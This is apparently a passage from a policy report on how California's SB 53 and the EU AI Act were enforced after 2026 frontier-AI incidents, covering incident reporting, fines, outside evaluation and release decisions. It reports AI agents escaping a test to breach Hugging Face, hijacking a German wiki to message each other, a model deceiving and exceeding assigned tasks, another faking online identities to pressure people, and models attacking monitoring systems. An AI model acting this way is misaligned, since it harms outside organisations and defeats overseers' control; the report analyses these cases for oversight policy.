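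Snow also spoke more than two weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence about falsified transcripts. Cal OES may have had non-public information from OpenAI, but if it relied on what was public at the time, the August reports gave it good reason to reconsider whether the deception condition was met. The agency's view is not final, because the Attorney General enforces the act and a court could interpret it differently. The Attorney General has since announced an investigation into the hack.

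The deception category was the only one that could have applied, but it was easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, omitted it and summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Officials who receive no incident reports cannot easily tell whether no qualifying incidents have occurred or companies have failed to report them.

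#### When did OpenAI discover the incident?

If a court found the breach reportable, it would also have to decide when the 15 days began. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before it linked its agents to the breach, and it acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. As the dates below show, the deadline depends heavily on what counts as discovery.

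| Possible date of discovery | What OpenAI had learned | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual activity on its research network came from a hacking evaluation | 12 July |
| 5 July | Someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal system | 20 July |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably involved in the Hugging Face breach | 4 August |

OpenAI could reasonably argue for 20 July, because the earlier events happened before the attack on Hugging Face and might not have met the definition by themselves. On 27 June, its on-call staff had advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. But if the law had required a report on the June events, it would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were still attacking Hugging Face, and Cal OES would have had very little time to act. A report on the events of 5 July would have come a week after the attack ended.

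### Why the public learned of the incidents anyway

Neither OpenAI's first statement nor Anthropic's account cites a legal duty to disclose. The sequence of events suggests other reasons for disclosing. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long. OpenAI's statement then prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to conduct their own. Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's.

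SB 53 may have indirectly influenced these disclosures. Its ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to be accurate if they choose to describe an incident, and large developers must cover incident response in their frameworks. But there is no direct evidence that either requirement led a company to disclose these events. KQED noted that AI developers face no equivalent of California's requirement that hacked companies reveal data breaches. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but KQED does not report whether those authorities included Cal OES.

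The companies disclosed far more than an SB 53 report would have required. OpenAI published a long technical report with dates, causes and planned changes. In August, its staff also told a security conference how the models had collaborated, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic described each of its three incidents and how each model had reasoned about its target. It also contacted the organisations its models had attacked, which SB 53 would not have required even for a reportable incident.

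OpenAI also let outsiders investigate within limits they had agreed with the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

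The investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the final week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators said the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit did not include how OpenAI investigated the breach or planned to prevent another. The report is therefore very informative about what the models did, but much less so about whether the company responded properly. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it remained an open question what OpenAI had known and when.

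Companies may not disclose every such incident. Mission Local also cited a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The German incident and Anthropic's review show that months can pass before outsiders hear of an intrusion, either because the company has not disclosed it or because it has not noticed it.

### Should developers have to report more?

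The best argument for broader reporting is that officials need information before they can judge how dangerous an event was. Under the current definition, a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that answering those questions often requires the information a report is supposed to produce. The law also leaves the first judgement to the developer, which has the most to lose from reporting.

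They would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Either deception or loss of control would still trigger a report, but neither would be required. They would also let an agency refine the categories as it learned which events mattered, and demand details when a first report was inadequate.

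For the Hugging Face breach, those details would include how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, and when it planned to resume testing. The August reports included some of these details. SB 53's form would not have required OpenAI to provide any of them, except where they fitted into the short description of the event.

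Broader reporting also has drawbacks. A vague duty to report "unexpected" behaviour could produce many trivial reports, because advanced models often try to cheat on difficult tests. Staff trying to contain an incident may have to stop to write about it. As with the internal-use summaries, a company might also look less carefully for problems if it has to report the ones it finds. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it chose to examine more than 141,000 runs, and a badly designed law could discourage that kind of search.

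Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce these drawbacks. A developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and officials could accept anonymised or combined reports so that companies do not suffer for finding problems. Minimum standards for the assessments behind these reports would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting by not looking for problems. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets, although Arnold and Llerena also want states to share important findings with the federal government and, where appropriate, with other companies that may be vulnerable.

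A narrower reform would require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's. It would not cover a model that only cheats on a test, and the number of reports would probably be manageable, judging by the three incidents in Anthropic's review. Anthropic and Meta both had problems in tests involving Irregular, so an early confidential report might also have helped the testing company's other customers check their own tests.

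This rule would still not have covered the warning signs inside OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July. To catch them, the state would also have to require developers to report when a model gains unauthorised control of their own systems. That seems worth the burden, because such a report would alert the state to a containment failure before anyone outside the company is harmed. Cal OES would also need staff who can quickly tell a serious warning from a routine software problem.

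The July 2025 version of SB 53 contained a broader duty that would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, since it required only that loss of control cause damage to "rights in money or property". Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and a court could plausibly count those costs as such damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach too. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

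### What Cal OES has published

Cal OES does not state on its SB 53 page how many incident reports, if any, it has received. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot obtain them through a records request.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As Johnson (2025) noted in CalMatters, the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. The Hugging Face breach was the best-known AI incident of 2026, but the first summary may not count it if Cal OES maintains its view that the breach fell below the threshold.

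## Investigations, information requests and fines

By early December 2026, the European Commission had asked developers many questions but had not announced any fines against them. California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. If enforcement has changed developers' conduct so far, it is because they expect investigations and penalties.

### What a violation would cost

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare what it would save with what it should expect to lose:

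expected cost = chance of a public case × (fine + legal costs + lost business).

A violation leads to a case only if someone notices it and the regulator then acts. If half of all violations are noticed and the regulator pursues a fifth of those, 10% of violations lead to a case.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is about 0.006% of that, or eight minutes' revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum is 3% of annual turnover. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, its annual turnover would be $68 billion and the maximum EU fine would be $2.04 billion, about 2,000 times California's. This is only an illustration, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, when a fast-growing company will have earned much less.

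Suppose a developer with the same revenue has promised to run a safety test that would delay a release by a week. The delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million, so it considers skipping the test. In the table, any fine is the maximum.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $2.04 billion |
| Expected fine with a 10% chance of a case | $100,000 | $204 million |
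| Chance at which the expected fine equals the $13 million saved | None, since even a certain fine is too small | 0.6% |

The Commission would probably fine a first offender much less than the maximum. But even if the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the saving if the chance of a case were above about 6%.

In California, most of the deterrent has to come from the other costs. Suppose a public case would cost the developer $5 million in legal fees and 0.5% of a quarter's revenue, or $85 million, in lost business:

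0.10 × ($1 million + $5 million + $85 million) = $9.1 million.

The developer would still expect to save money by skipping the test. Doubling the maximum fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost, while doubling the chance of a case would raise it to $18.2 million, more than the developer saves. On these numbers, California would gain far more from detecting violations and acting on them than from a larger fine. The estimate of lost business is the least certain. If customers don't care about the skipped test, the expected cost falls to $600,000.

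It is also unclear how a court would count violations. A developer that runs a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard may have committed one violation or 30. If each day counted separately, the maximum fine would be $30 million.

### The EU's cooperative year and its first formal requests

In the year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office relied on talks with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would continue them after August and use its formal powers only where talks were not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

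The talks were private, so it is hard to tell whether they changed developers' practices. The dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos model gives some indication of how the AI Office's coming powers affected negotiations. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic had declined a meeting about the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, had given the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

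Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic then offered ENISA access. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The approaching deadline may have contributed to Anthropic's offer, but the company was also under political pressure, and it made the offer to ENISA rather than to the AI Office, which holds the legal power.

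The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

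Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen said that these covered:

- how the developer protects its models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators;
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The AI Office's questions about outside evaluators suggest that it uses the Code of Practice as a yardstick, because the Code covers outside evaluation in much more detail than the Act does.

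A formal request for information makes a violation harder to hide. A developer that skipped a promised evaluation can admit it, give a misleading answer or refuse to reply. The Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer even if it broke no safety rule. If the developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

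#### Who received the safety questions

The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests, and accounts differ on when it formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said in August that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In September, Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to companies outside these informal talks, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

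By 12 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both American companies had already volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. This suggests that the Commission tried cooperation first and sent formal requests when that produced too little information. But Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so one or both companies may have received questions in August.

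#### From September's warnings to possible investigations

The Commission took a sharper tone in September. On the 11th, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned one before in connection with specific incidents.

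Withdrawal could cost a developer more than a fine. If the developer in the earlier example earned 15% of its revenue in the EU, losing those sales for three months would cost it $2.55 billion, compared with a maximum fine of $2.04 billion. The Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue before ordering a withdrawal, and could make any commitments the developer offered there legally binding. Those commitments might change safety practice more directly than a fine, because they could specify tests or security measures.

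The EU rules had also led OpenAI to file at least one incident report by then. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that the company had reported an incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident happened in the spring. OpenAI did not publicly confirm it until 5 September, although its leadership had reportedly known for weeks. If the company also waited until September to tell the AI Office, it would struggle to show that it had reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

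OpenAI and Anthropic were quicker to tell the Commission about the incidents they disclosed in July. In remarks carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so fear of an immediate penalty cannot explain this. The approach of 2 August or the relationships built during the cooperative year may have played a part.

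In November, the Commission asked the two companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not published the answers, which could show fairly directly whether the companies had changed their practices, though not whether they did so because of the law.

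On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

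An investigation would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell also thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sets out these objections and the Commission's response.

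An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compared it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. A regulator would want this power for that reason, but the comparison doesn't identify where the Act grants it. The Act's exemption for testing depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on where the harm occurs.

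The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when it took part in the breach. OpenAI had a continuing duty to assess and mitigate that model's systemic risks, and failing to contain it during an internal test could be evidence that the assessment was inadequate. This argument is harder to apply to the unreleased research model responsible for most of the activity. The case against Anthropic depends on which models took part in its incidents and whether the Act already covered them. The Commission has also asked whether any of the affected organisations were in the EU.

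OpenAI could also challenge a fine that was based only on its conduct in July, because the breach happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same weaknesses had continued after it gained that power.

These doubts reduce the expected penalty for careless internal testing, but don't make it negligible. If the developer in the earlier example thinks a court is 50% likely to accept the Commission's reading, its expected fine falls from $204 million to $102 million, which is still about eight times what it would save by skipping the test.

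### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to figures Virkkunen gave the European Parliament. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. They have to read frameworks and Model Reports, assess replies to information requests and, if necessary, test models themselves. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

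The Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to its page on the European Commission's website. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

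The AI Office still gets most of its information from the companies it supervises. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other organisations argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems more urgent than raising fines, because current fines are already big enough to matter to any developer that expects the AI Office to find a violation.

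### California's investigations and their legal basis

California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was strengthening his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The legislature was then considering a bill that would require the office to establish such a programme.

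The office's most prominent AI case at the time concerned xAI. In January, it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over sexually explicit images that its Grok chatbot generated of people without their consent. Bonta said that xAI would not "get a pass" for past conduct just because it stopped. The office acted within weeks, which shows that it can move quickly against an AI developer. But SB 53 did not apply, because such harm falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk. An SB 53 violation may also be harder to detect than the Grok images, which were public and easy to recognise as harmful, because it may consist of a developer's failure to run a test.

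Outsiders have nevertheless identified several possible violations of SB 53. These include the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's apparent failures to publish its Grok 4.5 card on time and to justify its June 2026 framework revision. Detecting them took little more than reading public documents and checking dates. The office has brought no known case. It may have found no violation, given such cases low priority or raised them privately. Other developers have not seen California punish a breach of SB 53, so they may reasonably assume that a case is unlikely.

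Bonta's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach is more serious, but it is weak evidence that SB 53 can be enforced effectively. Press reports tie the investigation to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreement with the state and to general consumer-protection and data law. Months before the breach, Bonta said that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of OpenAI's products because his office had helped oversee the restructuring. Under the agreement and these laws, he does not need to show that the breach was a critical safety incident, and Cal OES says it was not one.

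General consumer law can also carry larger penalties than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count violations by the number of people affected, so a case involving 400 customers could reach $1 million and one involving 100,000 could reach $250 million. The state would have to prove unlawful, unfair or deceptive business conduct, which may be difficult if the main victim was another technology company. SB 53 could still help with evidence because it requires OpenAI to publish a framework, which investigators can compare with what the company did.

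Other American action over the incidents also relies on older or more general laws. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and the company calls the case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by Axios. If OpenAI becomes more careful, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to SB 53.

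### What outsiders can check in California

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. As the table shows, this is fair for the confidential duties but too pessimistic about the public ones.

| Duty under SB 53 | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and covers the ten topics | Whether staff follow it |
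| Justify material changes within 30 days | Whether a justification appeared, using saved copies to find the changes | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Publish a transparency report by release | Its date and whether it has the required contents | Whether the company ran the tests as described |
| Report critical safety incidents | Very little, and only anonymised summaries from 2027 | Which incidents a company reported or decided not to report |
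| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use assessments | Nothing | Whether the company sent any summaries, and what they contained |

Enforcement through publicity works best when documents are missing or late. SB 53 did not create a regular process like the AI Office's information requests, in which officials ask several developers the same questions and compare the answers.

Cal OES could make compliance easier to judge without revealing secrets by, for example, publishing how many large developers sent the required summaries each quarter. If only five of the eight companies known to have this duty had filed, the legislature would know that something was wrong without learning the companies' names.

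### Federal attempts to override state laws

A developer may also take California's penalties less seriously because the federal government might override the law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

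The order cannot repeal SB 53. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The law appears to remain in force, and Cal OES was still applying it in August 2026. Industry and some Republican lawmakers have kept pressing for federal control. Bonta told Reuters that Congress should not have exclusive power to regulate AI, because it had been deadlocked over AI and data protection.

The November 2026 midterms probably reduced the risk that the federal government will block SB 53. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027, so a bill that cancels state laws without replacing them is less likely to pass. Democrats might still accept a federal safety law that replaces California's, and the Justice Department can challenge SB 53 in court without Congress.

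The threat of a federal override lowers the expected cost of a violation even if the override never happens. In the earlier example, the developer expected to lose $9.1 million by skipping its test. If it sees a 30% chance that the federal government will override SB 53 before the state can bring a case, and no other law would support a case, the expected loss falls to about $6.4 million. This reduction could affect long-term investments, such as hiring a compliance team, more than the publication of a document the company has already written.

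Overriding SB 53 would also make violations harder to detect, because developers would no longer have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports in the United States. The effect would be smaller for developers that also sell in the EU, because they would still have to give the AI Office the same information and face the same fines there. But much of that information would no longer be public.

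## Testing, security and release decisions

Some developers changed how they tested, secured and released models in 2026, and OpenAI's changes were the most visible. It attributed these changes to the Hugging Face breach and its own voluntary framework, not to the new laws. The most direct government influence on releases that year came from US federal export controls rather than a frontier AI law.

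### What the Code requires companies to do

SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks but doesn't otherwise tell them how to test or secure their models. The European Commission's Code of Practice goes further, with rules in its *Safety & Security Chapter* on outside evaluation, security and the decision to release a model.

| Practice | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required before release, with two exceptions | Describe the use of third parties |
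| Evaluators' time and access | At least 20 business days suits most tests; where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards | No rule |
| Security of weights | Must withstand skilled outsiders and insiders; listed measures or equivalents | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Decision to release | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | Describe how the company reviews tests and safeguards before release |

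A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also do so if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second exception could cover many releases, because the Code lets companies disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

Repeated use of the exception could let small capability gains add up without outside testing. Suppose a model that outsiders have evaluated scores 60 on a biology benchmark and its successor scores 61. The company judges the difference too small to matter and skips outside evaluation. If it keeps using the latest model as the reference for the next, and each scores one point higher, the tenth successor could score 70, ten points above the last model tested by outsiders. A reference model must normally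 have completed the Code's full risk assessment, but the Code does not clearly exclude one that itself relied on the exception. The company has to justify each use of the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office could notice the accumulated gains by comparing the reports.

The suggested testing time of 20 business days, or four weeks, is long by the industry's standards. xAI released Grok 4.7 40 days after Grok 4.6, so an evaluation of that length would take up most of that time unless it began before Grok 4.6 came out.

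On security, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A company must add governments if it expects them to attack. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models as well as staff. The listed measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, and running models in isolated computing environments so that they cannot copy themselves out. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

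The Code's rule on release also covers development and internal use. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead. On paper this is stricter than the leading companies' current pause pledges. METR found that voluntary frameworks commonly included promises to halt development, but by July 2026 the leading companies had weakened or dropped theirs, some by making them depend on what competitors do. The Code has no explicit exception based on competitors' actions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, so they are still committed to not proceeding with a model they consider too dangerous.

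The weakness is that each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. It could argue, for example, that its model adds little risk because rivals already sell similar ones. The AI Office would then have to show that this reasoning was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that a company skipped a required test.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators seem to have gained access in 2026, though much of this access goes beyond what the laws require or isn't clearly connected to them. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outsiders. METR's access to four companies' internal models also went beyond the law, since neither SB 53 nor the Code clearly requires outside tests of models that stay inside the company.

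xAI is a better candidate for a legal effect. It gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions, which is the kind of access the Code calls for, and xAI had signed the safety chapter. It published the results on 12 August 2026, ten days after the Commission gained the power to fine. However, the model card refers to xAI's own framework, and xAI may have had other reasons to want an independent opinion after a year of criticism.

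The UK AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted when they published it that the institute has no regulation to enforce. Its work shows that useful outside testing can happen without a law, although a signatory could perhaps count such testing towards its duties under the Code.

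The Code could make more difference to what evaluators may publish, and the change would be substantial if companies honour its terms. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 promised to let evaluators publish freely. Signatories now agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models after release, unless a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

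There is little public evidence yet that the laws have led to more independent evaluation. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the leading frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, and the AI Office was still asking developers about evaluators' access in August.

### Security and monitoring during development

The best-documented security change is OpenAI's expansion of its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. Before July, monitoring focused on internal use of the company's models and on its main reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), and did not cover every run that used tools. In August, OpenAI described a much broader system, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot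 establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company has little reason to spend that much on a measure that exists only on paper, so the estimate, though self-reported, is better evidence of changed conduct than a new clause in a framework.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also listed stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began. The new test meets at least part of that recommendation.

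The breach probably did more than the Code to prompt these changes, although encryption and isolation are both on the Code's list of security measures. OpenAI had signed the Code about a year before the breach but strengthened its systems within weeks of it. Until then, OpenAI had either met the Code with weaker measures or not yet fully implemented it, a delay the AI Office tolerated during the first year.

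The law may still have added pressure. A serious incident can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework, and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The two events were too close together to separate their effects by timing alone. But OpenAI attributed the changes to the breach, Astra's cyber capabilities and rapid progress in its research, and did not mention a legal duty in its August announcement.

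The new safeguards have since had at least one real test. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's isolation had failed again, but this time the company detected the failure and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By November, OpenAI said it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

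Much less is public about security at other developers. They may have improved just as much, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. The Code requires signatories to describe their security measures to the AI Office, so the Office can judge them much better than anyone else outside the companies.

### The main release decisions of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back or restricted models in 2026. A legal duty was relevant to every decision below, but the companies explained their decisions by citing the models' capabilities or behavior.

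| Decision | Stated cause | Legal duty in play |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April | Its cyber capabilities | Follow the cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework; the Code's rule on acceptable risk |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August to September | Critical cyber capability; safeguards needed strengthening | Follow its Frontier Governance Framework; the Code's rule on acceptable risk |
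| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Deception and going beyond its assigned tasks | The same, if OpenAI considered this a loss-of-control risk |
| OpenAI says stricter standards slow its releases, 18 November | Stronger evidence of safety before each stage | The Code's rule on acceptable risk |

#### Mythos Preview

Of these decisions, Anthropic's was the most closely connected to a document written for the law. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 required it to follow, covered cyber risks, while its voluntary policy did not. The Code also gives staged access, starting with vetted users, as an example of a safeguard.

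But neither law required this restriction. Staged access is only one of the Code's examples, and the compliance framework leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to be careful with a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software its customers use. The law may have supported a decision Anthropic would probably have made anyway.

#### Astra

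OpenAI delayed Astra under a rule that predates both sets of duties. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with High capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. For models with Critical capability, it also promised safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

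OpenAI used the delay to train Astra to resist more attacks and to stay within its instructions. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks, along with security systems they could attack instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These are different models, so the delay does not necessarily explain the whole improvement.

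When OpenAI announced the coming release of Astra, it planned to give advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers, then to people doing defensive security work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI justified both the delay and the staged release under its own framework.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jain said it was highly deceptive by the company's standards and willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

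Some news reports called this a delay and others called it a cancellation. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited longer and got a different version.

This decision is the best evidence that the laws have not held safety practices at the legal minimum. Lying about a task and doing more than the user asked are serious faults, but they do not by themselves amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI also did not report that the model had crossed a danger threshold, so a company that aimed only to comply with California law could probably have released it. It is less clear whether the Code would have allowed release, because it requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, and its definition of that risk mentions deception.

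#### Slower releases in general

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. The company still released models quickly, launching GPT-6 Astra in early September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

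When OpenAI announced its legal framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This is consistent with its explanations of the release decisions, though a company has a motive to present its caution as voluntary.

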